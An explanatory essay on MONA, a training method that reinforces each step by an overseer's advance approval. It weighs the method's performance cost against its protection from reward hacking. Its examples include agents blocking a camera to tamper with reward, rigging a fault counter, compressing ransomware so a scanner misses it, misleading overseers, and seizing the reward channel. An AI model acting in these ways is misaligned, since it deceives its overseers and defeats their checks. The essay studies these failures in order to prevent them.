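# Task performance of myopic optimization with far-sighted human approval

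## How short-sighted training can produce far-sighted behaviour

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, is a method for training AI agents on tasks that take several steps. In *MONA*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed it as a safeguard against agents that learn to collect reward in ways their designers never wanted. Most training methods let success at the end of a task reinforce whatever the agent did along the way. MONA reinforces each step only according to its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a group or another AI system, and judges without seeing how the task turns out. The idea comes from a 2014 proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for "approval-directed" agents, which take whatever action their overseer would rate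 most highly after reflection.

An agent that doesn't optimize for later reward has no incentive to tamper with it. But some good strategies can be recognized as good only from their results, and an overseer who has to judge them in advance won't approve them. People disagree about how much this reduces performance, and understanding the disagreement requires some basic reinforcement learning.

### Reward, policy and value

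In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and moves to a new state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) illustrates this with chess. The states are board positions, the actions are moves, and the reward is zero until the game ends, when it is 1, 0 or −1. One complete attempt at the task is called an episode.

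The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines it as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to everything it might write next.

A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. One move in a board game, one turn of a conversation, or one request to a website is a step. Designers can also group a hundred clicks and keystrokes into a single step if they prefer to judge larger pieces of work.

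Foresight enters through the value function, which gives the total future reward an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the relation behind many training methods, known as Bellman's equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^*(s') \right]$$

In words, the best attainable value of a state *s* is the reward for the best action *a* plus the expected best value of the next state *s′*, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Temporal-difference learning turns this into a training rule. After each action, the algorithm moves its estimate for the state the agent has just left towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has just reached. Over many repetitions, a reward at the end of the task raises the estimates for earlier and earlier states, until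 it reaches the early moves that made it possible. In chess, for example, a pawn sacrifice on move 12 acquires a high value if wins tend to follow it.

Developers of language models often use a cruder method. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes widely used methods that compute one score for the whole episode and apply it equally to every token, or word fragment, that the model produced. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. A wrong tool call at turn 3 would then receive the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The crude and refined methods have the same effect here, because both let later outcomes reinforce the agent's earlier actions. The term ordinary reinforcement learning covers both, and its optimization horizon, meaning the number of steps whose rewards can reinforce the present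 one, is the whole episode.

### Why a long horizon makes tampering pay

Reinforcement learning gets most of its power from passing reward back to earlier actions, but this also creates problems. A reward is a measurement made by a program, sensor or person. Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways an agent can score well without doing the job: reward gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the measurement, and reward tampering, where it changes the measurement, for instance by gluing a picture in front of the camera that checks its work.

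Tampering seldom increases an agent's reward at the moment it happens. In a 2025 interview with MONA co-author David Lindner for the podcast AXRP, Filan described it as an investment that the agent makes now to collect high reward later. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in a small grid world where the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and every move subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode no longer ends after one box, and the agent can push in two. If this detour takes twenty extra moves, the agent loses 0.2 in reward for those moves but gains 1 for the second box.

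Ordinary training credits that extra 1 to the earlier move that blocked the camera, so the agent learns to block the camera. With a horizon of one step, the blocking move receives only its own reward of −0.01, so training doesn't favour it. Unfortunately, the same is true of every legitimate move that only brings a box nearer the hole, so myopia alone removes the incentive to work towards any later reward, as well as the incentive to tamper.

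This hardly matters in a grid world, but it becomes more serious as agents become more capable. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent may conclude that its designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. No observation could refute that conclusion, and it gives the agent a motive to take over the reward channel. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) extends the argument: an agent that had neutralized everyone able to stop it could secure maximal reward from then on. Such a plan takes effort at first and brings reward only later, so an agent needs a long horizon to benefit from it. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia as one proposed solution, but they have concerns about it.

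### What the agent still has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the intuition precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decision and the rewards that count towards its objective. They take their key concept, the "instrumental control incentive", from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). An agent has this incentive on a variable if influencing the variable is a means of getting more reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a reward.

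One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the system can gain by changing those opinions. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward, which removes the incentive to change them.

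MONA makes a similar cut, but across time. By Theorem 3.1 in Farquhar and colleagues, an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive, at each action, on every state and reward from then until the end of the episode. A MONA agent has one on the state that its action directly produces, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not on any later state or reward. The proof follows the arrows that start at the action. In ordinary training, they run through the chain of states to each later reward. Under MONA, those later rewards are not part of the objective for this action, so no path through a later state reaches anything in that objective.

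The result applies to what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward through an unwanted strategy that requires at least two steps. It does not address cheating within a single step, so a MONA agent can still gain by winning approval through any means that step allows, including a misleading account of its plan. The theorem also requires approval to be independent of outcomes, so they rule out approval based on an action's observed consequences. An overseer who waited to see the end of the task before scoring its beginning would restore the causal links that the theorem assumes are absent.

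A model may pursue long-range goals even if its training gave it no incentive to do so. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and a model trained myopically need not think myopically. It may have picked up long-range goals elsewhere, such as from the text it learned to predict. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a model could still attempt a long scheme, and claim only that training would not reward it for the scheme's eventual success.

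### The two objectives

Write $s_i$ for the state at step *i*, $a_i$ for the action there and *T* for the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximizes the present reward plus the expected value of everything after it:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Delete the second term, which amounts to setting γ to zero, and purely myopic optimization remains. MONA fills the gap with a number from the overseer:

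$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. If that estimate equalled the best attainable future value, the two objectives would favour the same actions. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, call the usual source of planning "foresight-via-optimization" and their replacement "foresight-via-reward". In the grid world, an overseer can approve of the honest move that brings the box nearer the hole because its purpose is obvious, whereas moving a box in front of the camera looks odd.

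Training reinforces each step because it looked useful for what should follow. A policy that takes such steps one after another carries out a long plan, even though no reward from the end of the plan was used to reinforce the steps at its beginning. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to language models, which learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

Developers commonly tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers supply the reward, and they typically optimize one response at a time. Lindner told Filan that this is already more or less MONA. The two methods differ when an agent works through many steps before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

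### A patch and a redesign

For example, an agent might maintain software with a recurring fault. It can apply a quick patch, which earns a reward of 1 now and nothing later, or begin a redesign, which earns 0 now, 0 at the next step and 3 at the step after that. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares totals, 1 against 3, and settles on the redesign. Purely myopic training compares 1 with 0 and settles on the patch. Under MONA the patch scores 1 plus its approval and the redesign scores 0 plus its approval. The agent therefore learns to redesign only if the approval for the redesign exceeds the approval for the patch by more than 1. Some possible overseers, each of whom gives the patch an approval of 0:

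| What the overseer thinks of the redesign | Approval for redesign | Patch total | Redesign total | MONA agent learns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the full benefit | 3 | 1 | 3 | redesign |
| Gives the benefit an even chance | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | redesign |
| Gives the benefit one chance in four | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | patch |
| Sees no benefit | 0 | 1 | 0 | patch |

An overseer's error reduces performance only when it changes which option comes out ahead. The overseer in the second row is wrong by half, but this does no harm because any belief above one chance in three keeps the same option ahead. A lenient overseer who adds 5 to every score does no harm either, because the gap between the two options doesn't change.

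The choice of units can also cause problems, even when the overseer judges well. If the overseer scores every action from 0 to 1, the gap in approval between the redesign and the patch can never exceed 1, so the redesign can at best tie with the patch, however strongly the overseer prefers it. Approval has to be on the same scale as the immediate reward, or it cannot outweigh a small immediate gain.

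The last two rows end in the same patch and the same loss of 2, but for different reasons. In the last row, the overseer does not foresee the benefit. The standard example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. In the row above, the overseer foresees the benefit but underrates it. Filan described such a case to Lindner. An agent proposes an unusual business plan and a simulation forecasts excellent results, but the overseer distrusts the forecast and marks the plan down.

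These failures need different fixes. Better calibration may be enough when the overseer underrates a benefit, because the overseer has already considered it. Calibration cannot help when the overseer never thought of the benefit, so a more expert overseer or the agent itself has to supply the idea. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain an action before the overseer scores it, but they acknowledge that this also gives the agent a chance to mislead the overseer.

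### Observed reward and true performance

So far the 3 has stood for a real benefit, but the observed reward recorded in training can differ from true performance, meaning how well the agent did what its designers wanted. For example, the "redesign" might replace the fault counter with one that always reads zero. Two steps later the system registers no faults and gives a reward of 3, while the software is as broken as before. Ordinary reinforcement learning still learns to do this, for an observed reward of 3 and a true performance of 0. A MONA agent whose overseer sees no point in touching the counter applies the patch instead and gets 1 on both measures.

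A drop in observed reward does not by itself show that an agent has become worse at its job. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims at total observed reward and MONA does not, so MONA will score lower on that measure "almost by definition", as Farquhar and colleagues write. Checking whether anything of value was lost requires a standard that was not used in training. In their coding experiment, the agent writes tests and then a program to pass them. Its success on its own tests feeds into the observed reward, while a separate set of better tests, never used in training, measures true performance. Go needs no second standard because its rules define winning exactly, so failing to learn Move 37 would be a real loss.

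### Imitation and process supervision

MONA resembles two older approaches closely enough that people confuse them. One is imitation learning, which trains an agent to reproduce what an expert does. Like MONA, it keeps later reward from influencing earlier steps, but it limits the agent to the expert's repertoire, so an agent imitating an expert who always patches will do the same. A MONA agent can try a redesign that the overseer would never have thought of, and training will reinforce the attempt if the overseer recognizes its worth. MONA therefore has an advantage over imitation wherever people can judge plans better than they can invent them. Lindner described MONA to Filan as a point on a spectrum from imitation to ordinary reinforcement learning.

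MONA is confused with process supervision partly because the term has changed meaning. According to Lindner, some researchers once used "process supervision" for exactly what MONA does. The term then came to usually mean scoring each step while still training the agent on the sum of the scores over the episode. Scoring each step resembles MONA's use of approval, but training on the sum makes the agent optimize over the whole episode.

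In the software example, training that sums everything makes the patch worth 1 plus its step score and the redesign worth 3 plus its step score. The agent then learns to redesign unless the overseer scores the patch higher by more than 2, whereas under MONA it learns to redesign only if the overseer scores the redesign higher by more than 1. If the redesign is sound, summed scoring can let the agent learn it despite a sceptical overseer. If the redesign is the rigged fault counter, an overseer who finds it strange and marks it down by 1 stops it under MONA but not under summed scoring. Farquhar and colleagues add that summed scores push an agent towards a process that both looks good and achieves a high outcome reward, which can make a bad process harder to spot.

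The source of the feedback and how far back it reinforces earlier steps are thus separate choices, so experimenters can vary one while holding the other fixed. Farquhar and colleagues do this with their language-model agents. The MONA agent and its ordinary counterpart receive the same scores at each step, and they differ only in whether the later score also reinforces the earlier step.

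## The case that the loss is small or worth accepting

Christiano expected an approval-directed agent to be about as useful as one that pursues its own goals, so he saw little to lose by training on approval. Farquhar and the other MONA researchers expect a loss, but they think it becomes worth accepting once AI systems are far more capable than people and nobody can rely on measured outcomes to tell whether the systems did well. Someone could accept either view and reject the other, though both depend on judging a step being easier than inventing it.

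### Arthur and Hugh

*Approval directed agents*, the website Arbital's copy of Christiano's 2014 essay, explains his design through an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should rate one action above another whenever he expects it to have better consequences, so any foresight in Arthur's behaviour comes through Hugh's ratings.

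No other way of choosing actions would earn higher ratings from Hugh, but this doesn't make Arthur a good agent. In chess, Arthur should make moves that are actually good, but it makes moves that Hugh would think are good. Because an action has to look good to both of them, Christiano accepts that Arthur can't make better decisions than the less capable of the two.

Christiano argues that using Arthur can be better than having Hugh do the job himself, because the Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can be far more capable than the Hugh who would otherwise do the work. The rating process is hypothetical, so the real Hugh doesn't have to rate anything while any number of Arthurs act on predictions of what he would say. The imagined Hugh can think about a decision for longer than would be practical, and he can use powerful computers, many assistants and even hindsight. Arthur can also help Hugh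 become a better overseer for its successors.

Christiano's boldest argument is that Hugh could rate smaller decisions than chess moves, such as the program's choices about which lines of play to explore. If he could think in depth about each of billions of such choices per second, the resulting system could be much smarter than he is. By following search steps he approved, it might find a brilliant move that he would have rejected on sight. Hugh's ability would then limit the system much less, provided that he can recognize a good search step and that designers can build a system whose thinking divides into steps he can rate. A chess search naturally divides into such steps, unlike the computation inside a neural network.

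Some of Christiano's optimism about performance doesn't carry over to MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues. Christiano lets the imagined Hugh use hindsight, but MONA's protection fails if approval depends on an action's actual outcome. Christiano also sees it as a benefit that a system built from approved steps may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, while Farquhar and colleagues want training to favour only strategies that the overseer understands.

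Hugh also has to assign ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur recklessly drives even though Hugh knows whether the bridge will collapse. Christiano recommends ratings that reflect what is at stake. Hugh could give 1 for whichever action turns out to be right, 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, and 0.999 for needless caution. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put now has about 0.999, so Arthur stays put.

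Christiano expects approval-directed behaviour to capture the benefits of goal-directed behaviour in most situations, provided the ratings are sensible. One reason is that the two often coincide. A programmer deciding what a function should do next very often asks what the end result should be, so an opinion about the next action already reflects the goal. Christiano also expects mistakes to be mild. If Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, he gets a half-hearted agent, Arthur, and soon notices. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects, some of its intelligence goes unused, which Christiano calls a serious problem but one that people can fix by trial and error. This last point seems too hopeful, because Hugh can't tell that Arthur passed over an excellent plan unless he has some idea of what that plan would have achieved.

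One of Christiano's three main concerns was whether an approval-directed agent is generally as useful as a goal-directed one, or only when its overseer is extremely powerful. He described himself as cautiously optimistic. In a later online discussion, he wrote that he didn't see why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage compared with a reinforcement learner, though he could see why an imitation learner would be. This comment doesn't show that there is no such disadvantage.

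He also set a demanding test for the approach. If people can automate a task with a given amount of resources, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it with not much more. He admitted that a version built with the technology of the time would fall short of the best systems in most domains. For example, it is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to build a system that can explain to an operator why a particular motor command is right. His claim that the loss would be small applies to a mature form of the method.

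### Long-term ends through short-term preferences

Christiano's essay on what he calls act-based agents, also on Arbital, addresses the concern that an agent guided only by what its user would like it to do next may be unsuited to long projects. Act-based agents include approval-directed agents, imitation learners, and agents that learn which actions the user would prefer. All of them serve the user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning preferences about the next action based on where that action leads.

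A chess player may want to castle, keep a bishop, win the game, earn respect for a research team by winning, and live a fulfilling life. Castling is the narrowest of these goals, and the player wants it because of the broader ones. An agent that castles at the right moment serves them all without having any goal that extends past the move. On the next turn it asks again, and the player's answer takes the new position into account, so the agent can carry out the player's long-term plan one move at a time.

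An act-based agent should act on the preference the user would have after reflection. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, has a neural network that suggests a move immediately and a search that examines many continuations before choosing a move. The choice it would make after a long search is still only a preference about the next move, but it reflects much more foresight than the network's first suggestion. The user's preference after reflection is the human equivalent of that choice. An agent acting on it might question an instruction that the user would withdraw after thinking for longer.

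Christiano acknowledges that such agents "only have as much foresight as the user", and he regards this as part of what makes them robust. Users therefore have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, which he thinks is realistic because they can use any technology they have, including other act-based agents, and can delegate to people they trust. They also don't need to be quite as smart as the AI. He suggests it would be fine if a person took a few days to evaluate a decision the AI made in a few seconds.

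This still leaves out actions that nobody can understand, because the agent doesn't take an action if people can't see how it helps them. In an interview, Christiano described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator, justified by physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently close off a large range of things the AI could do. He also meant human involvement to last at most until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable. His argument that the loss is small applies to that period, and he saw little reason to plan much further ahead.

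### What the MONA researchers would give up

Farquhar and colleagues begin by conceding that MONA will earn less observed reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, and that some of the strategies it misses would have been very good by any standard. For this reason they advise developers not to train current systems with MONA.

That advice depends on a judgement about present risks. When an agent cheats today, developers can usually notice, change the reward and retrain the agent, which Farquhar and colleagues call patching. They recommend more monitoring before anyone resorts to MONA. In early 2025, Shah wrote in the discussion under their blog post that there wasn't much serious reward hacking, so developers probably didn't want to use the method yet. The advice will no longer apply once serious reward hacking becomes common.

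Patching works only if someone notices the bad behaviour and can correct it without breaking the agent. Developers must also be able to switch the agent off and replace it before it does serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues expect these conditions to fail as agents become more capable. In their example, an agent trained to make money using a computer discovers that it can send ransomware by email. Nobody foresaw this, but a scanner that checks outgoing code catches it. If developers then train the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, training doesn't favour compression, because compressed code looks no better to the overseer than uncompressed code.

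Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. They would therefore consider MONA earlier in special cases where developers can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures.

Their argument for giving up strategies that nobody understands is that a high reward can have two explanations. People may simply never have discovered the strategy, or the strategy may be bad and the reward may have failed to register this in unfamiliar conditions. Overseers can't, in general, tell which is true. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the right choice depends on how much there is to gain and lose, and on how likely training is to find each kind of strategy. A simple calculation makes this more concrete. Let *p* be the probability that an opaque strategy with a high reward is truly good, *G* the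 gain if it is, and *L* the harm if it isn't. Giving up such strategies is worthwhile when

$$pG < (1-p)L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If developers catch and patch bad strategies before they do much harm, *L* might be 1. With *G* at 10, developers should then give up opaque strategies only if fewer than one in eleven is good. If *L* is 1,000 and *G* is still 10, they should give them up unless more than 99 per cent are good. The same strategies can be worth keeping now but not later, purely because the harm from a bad one has grown. In Go, where the reward can't be wrong, *p* is 1 for a winning strategy and giving it up is always a loss.

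These numbers are illustrative. Farquhar and colleagues don't estimate the real ones, and they say the trade-off needs more empirical work. The formula also leaves out a further loss, which occurs when an overseer understands a good plan but underrates it and which brings no safety benefit.

Even if the trade is good for the world, developers have to agree to it. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues hope that a coalition would support AI designs that are good enough, rather than as capable as possible, so long as people could still have the nice things they want. They call this hope a gamble.

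### Whether judging is easier than inventing

Training on approval can make an agent better at a task than its overseer only if the overseer recognizes good steps they wouldn't have thought of. How often that happens depends on what the overseer has to judge. The overseer could judge whether the agent's action would help them finish the task alone. This is very safe, but the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan, so an action that only a better planner could exploit gets no approval. Farquhar and colleagues generally prefer that the overseer predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. The overseer then has to see why the action helps, but doesn't have to know how to finish the task.

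Lindner told Filan that he finds research proposals much easier to evaluate than to come up with, and that when he advises students he quite often sees a great idea he wouldn't have had himself. An agent trained on his approval might therefore become a much better researcher than he is, and better researchers could train an even better one. Lindner thinks such agents could be significantly superhuman and could, for instance, automate research on AI alignment. He doesn't claim that they would match what training on outcomes might achieve with luck or a well-specified reward.

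Lindner's example is persuasive for ideas whose merit is clear from reading them. It is weaker evidence about long projects, because calling a proposal great means predicting that the project will work out, and Lindner doesn't say how often the proposals he admired did. A student is also under less pressure to please than an agent in training. Training reinforces the highest-scoring of a great many attempts, and some of those will score highest because they exploit a weakness in the judge. Ryan Carey made a related point in reply to Christiano on Arbital. He wrote that actions resembling what people ordinarily do may well be good if they are close to acceptable behaviour, but that an agent that optimizes can still find extreme cases with catastrophic results.

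*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) considers a system that learns to maximize the approval of a person who can consult a copy of the model. If people are much better at recognizing good ideas than at producing them, this system should outperform one that learns by imitation. But it might also produce ideas that sound convincing and turn out to be useless. Everyone can see the problem when such ideas fail quickly, but if they take a very long time to fail, the method looks better than it is.

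The premise supports Hubinger's comparison of approval with imitation, but it doesn't show that training on approval will work as well as training on outcomes, which doesn't require anyone to recognize a good step in advance. To show that the loss is small, Christiano would need a stronger premise, that overseers can recognize nearly all the valuable steps that training on outcomes would have taught. Farquhar and colleagues only need approval to produce agents good enough to make the loss worth accepting.

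The difficulty of judging an idea relative to inventing it probably varies a lot by task. A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues suggested that MONA might work as well as the best outcome-trained models where a good idea is obvious once proposed. Where good ideas are hard to judge but even harder to invent, the commenter worried that the agent would become too sycophantic. Where judging is harder than inventing, the agent doesn't help, because the overseer is essentially working alone.

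On everyday tasks, an agent can still succeed when its overseer makes mistakes. Shah gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the "Menu" link, but at the next step can approve going back and then clicking "Book". The agent wastes a few clicks but still gets the table. Shah took no position on how such an agent would compare with one trained on outcomes. His example depends on the overseer noticing the mistake and the agent being able to undo it, and both are less likely in the middle of a long project.

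Another commenter asked whether an AI overseer could choose the actions itself. Training on its approval might lead the agent to actions the overseer would have chosen, to actions that seem impressive but are useless, or to clever actions the overseer wouldn't have thought of. One of the researchers replied that true performance rose during MONA training in both language-model experiments, which looks like the third outcome. But the researcher also noted that some of the feedback came from facts, such as whether the code passed its tests and whether the loan decision was correct. In the coding experiment, the researchers had also told the agent, but not the overseer, to be a bad programmer. The improvement therefore doesn't clearly show that judging actions is easier than inventing them.

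Filan, who is sceptical that MONA works, proposed a more direct test using Go. Researchers would take a model about as good as a strong amateur, use its evaluations of positions as the approval, and see how far beyond amateur level a new program could get. Lindner called it a great experiment. He expected the program to miss some exceptionally good moves, perhaps including Move 37, but thought it might still reach a significantly superhuman level. The test would also show how much weaker the program was than one trained in the ordinary way.

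### The cost of training and the quality of the result

A method can be uncompetitive because training a system with it costs too much, or because the finished system isn't good enough. Hubinger calls a method training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing all of that lead. A method is performance-competitive if the system it produces can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

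Christiano's claim that approval-directed agents would capture most of the benefits is about performance. His views on how hard they would be to train were more mixed. He noted that there is much more data about what leads to what than about what users approve of, which could make approval harder to learn. But approval can also be easy to collect. He had recently written a function that used a mediocre rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice.

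He also suggested that human oversight during an agent's operation would be acceptable if it added less than 1 per cent to the cost. If an agent takes 5 seconds to make a decision and a person takes two full days to evaluate it, the evaluation takes about 35,000 times as long. If an hour of the agent's time costs the same as an hour of the person's, people can evaluate only about one decision in 3.5 million before reaching that limit. The agent would have to predict their judgement of all the others.

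Farquhar and colleagues' concession is also about performance, since a MONA agent can be efficient to train and still miss the best strategies. Filan asked Lindner whether training might be more efficient, because MONA doesn't have to pass rewards back through a long episode. Lindner agreed that this saves some computation but said that approval is expensive to collect. He had also seen MONA make better use of data in some experiments, where the agent discovered good first steps more easily, training reinforced them, and the agent explored further from there. He didn't think it was settled whether MONA is more efficient overall.

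A commenter on the MONA blog post asked why companies weren't already using the method if it produced capable agents, since it should be easy to scale. Shah declined to speculate about companies' reasons, but he didn't think any AI lab was so competent that he couldn't suggest improvements. His answer weakens the objection but doesn't show that the method is competitive. Developers could have avoided it because of either kind of drawback.

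Developers can also reduce the performance loss by spending more on oversight. Farquhar and colleagues would let an overseer spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences of an action before scoring it, as long as nobody checks what actually happens. Such an overseer would probably miss fewer good steps, but a team that paid for this much research across a whole training run could easily lose its lead.

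## The case that the loss is large

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (2023) that an overseer who spends thousands of hours on one decision may still know less about a project than the agent that has been working on it. He examines a version of the method he learned from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, which Shah later confirmed was the same idea as MONA. Byrnes agrees that it stops training from reinforcing small grabs for power that nobody noticed, but he thinks it would reduce performance so much that the AI might be unable to do anything significant.

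Byrnes defines the loss by imagining two companies. Team A has to train its AI this way, while Team B can do whatever makes its AI most powerful. The difference in power between the two AIs is the "alignment tax". He thought the tax might be zero or even negative for the systems of 2023, which weren't very good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes, but he expects it to become very large as AI approaches the ability to transform the world. His estimate assumes that such an AI will learn roughly as a human brain does, and he warns that it may not hold for language models, which Farquhar and colleagues trained in their main experiments. He has kept this view, writing in a comment on his essay *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that he rules out MONA mainly "for capabilities reasons".

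### Working for an overseer who never sees the results

In Karnofsky's version, the AI thinks for a while without access to the outside world and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. Overseers examine a small fraction of these proposals before anyone carries them out. Training then adjusts only the thinking that led to the proposal.

Byrnes thinks such an AI is much stranger than an employee who doesn't care about the company. Even a lazy employee knows that people answer emails and that a performance review is coming. He asks readers to imagine writing an email while firmly believing that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then read the email at the Pearly Gates and send them to heaven or hell. The world doesn't end, but they believe the same thing about the next email. Someone in this position cares whether an email works only to the extent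 that the boss can tell in advance.

Byrnes expects a model to develop some desires about the future even under myopic training, because predicting the future helps it predict whether the overseer will approve. When he estimates the performance loss, he ignores this and assumes the method works as intended.

One problem is that the overseer lacks context. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the overseer can't know that without understanding the design, the metallurgy and everything the AI has worked out so far. The overseer would have to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar proposals as the one that advances the project, not just recognize it as reasonable. Byrnes expects the project to go worse than if the overseer had done it alone, unless each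 evaluation comes close to repeating the work.

In Shah's account of MONA, the overseer can see the history of the agent's actions. This helps, but reading the history of a long engineering project is a lot of work. When Filan asked Lindner what happens if approval can't distinguish a good step from a bad one, Lindner suggested another reason for hope. Training then doesn't push the agent towards the good step or away from it, so the agent keeps its initial habits. A language model that already asks suppliers sensible questions could go on asking them. However, it wouldn't learn to choose better questions, which training on outcomes might teach it to do.

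Byrnes also expects the agent to be bad at gathering information. In his example, an AI designing a laser sensor says it is unsure how to calculate a legal safety limit and proposes buying the official standard for $225. The standard is worth buying only if the AI really is unsure. The overseer can't see whether it is, and their own uncertainty is a poor guide because they and the AI know different things. Training therefore favours purchases that look as though they would resolve the AI's confusion, whether or not they do.

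The size of this loss depends on what the AI can do within one step. Karnofsky's version lets the AI consult a stored copy of the internet while it thinks. If a lookup there improves the AI's proposal, the approval for the proposal also reinforces the lookup. The problem remains for information that the AI can get only by acting in the world, such as a supplier's answer or the result of a physical experiment.

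Byrnes's last example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which he uses to show that an overseer would reject good actions whose reasons people can't follow. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks it is a weaker example than it seems. Lee Sedol was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move, and when he came back he thought hard about it instead of dismissing it. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to understand the idea behind it. Filan guesses that a strong amateur would have rated it poorly, but that the best players of 2016 might have rated it highly.

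He thinks AI's opening moves are better examples. Some looked bad to experts until they tried several natural replies and found that the program had an answer to each. Looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to see this, in a game that typically lasts about 200. This suggests that overseers can recover some of the loss by exploring hypothetical continuations. But Go's rules determine exactly what position follows each move, and someone overseeing an aeroplane project has no such rules.

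### Whether the overseer can keep up

Christiano proposes using AI to strengthen a weak overseer. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a person works with many copies of an AI. Training then produces a faster AI that can do what the group could, and copies of the new AI help the person in the next round. If this worked well enough, the overseer would remain more capable than the agent and approve most of the good steps. Byrnes has never believed IDA would work well. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), he tries to save the idea of approval-directed agents without relying on IDA.

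Byrnes begins with an argument by Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents. An AI that tries to maximize a person's future approval has a reason to deceive or manipulate them. If it judges each plan by what the person thinks now, a plan to manipulate them scores badly, because they would object to it. But even one human considers several plans a second, so no real overseer could judge all of an AI's plans. The AI would need to use a learned imitation of the overseer in its planning, and this imitation would contain only the overseer's knowledge. Byrnes imagines an AI inventing nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The imitation can't rate this plan, because the overseer doesn't know what the phrase means.

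A commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the imitation could understand well enough to rerun the experiments. The AI also started without the concept, so it must have built it from other concepts that may be easier to grasp. Such explanations would help when the chain of explanation is short.

Byrnes gives part of his case against IDA in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Someone who studies a hard subject for months changes as they learn. A language model trained to imitate that person has fixed weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so it has to reproduce the effects of months of study using only the text in front of it. Byrnes imagines removing all linear algebra from a model's training data and then giving the model linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that it couldn't build on them. Understanding eigenvectors requires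 understanding matrices first, and the model has only a limited number of processing layers to work through the whole chain each time it produces a token. He argues that writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would find its own notes as hard to understand as the textbooks.

One commenter disagreed about the notes, arguing that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself and later absorb quickly what had taken many steps to work out. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as linear algebra from scratch. Another pointed to a February 2026 method from Sakana AI that turns new material into weight updates almost instantly, though Byrnes didn't count this as real continual learning. Under the essay on approval, a third commenter noted that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from the FrontierMath benchmark and suspected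 that the case against IDA proved too much. Byrnes's prediction about the linear algebra experiment was untested when he wrote.

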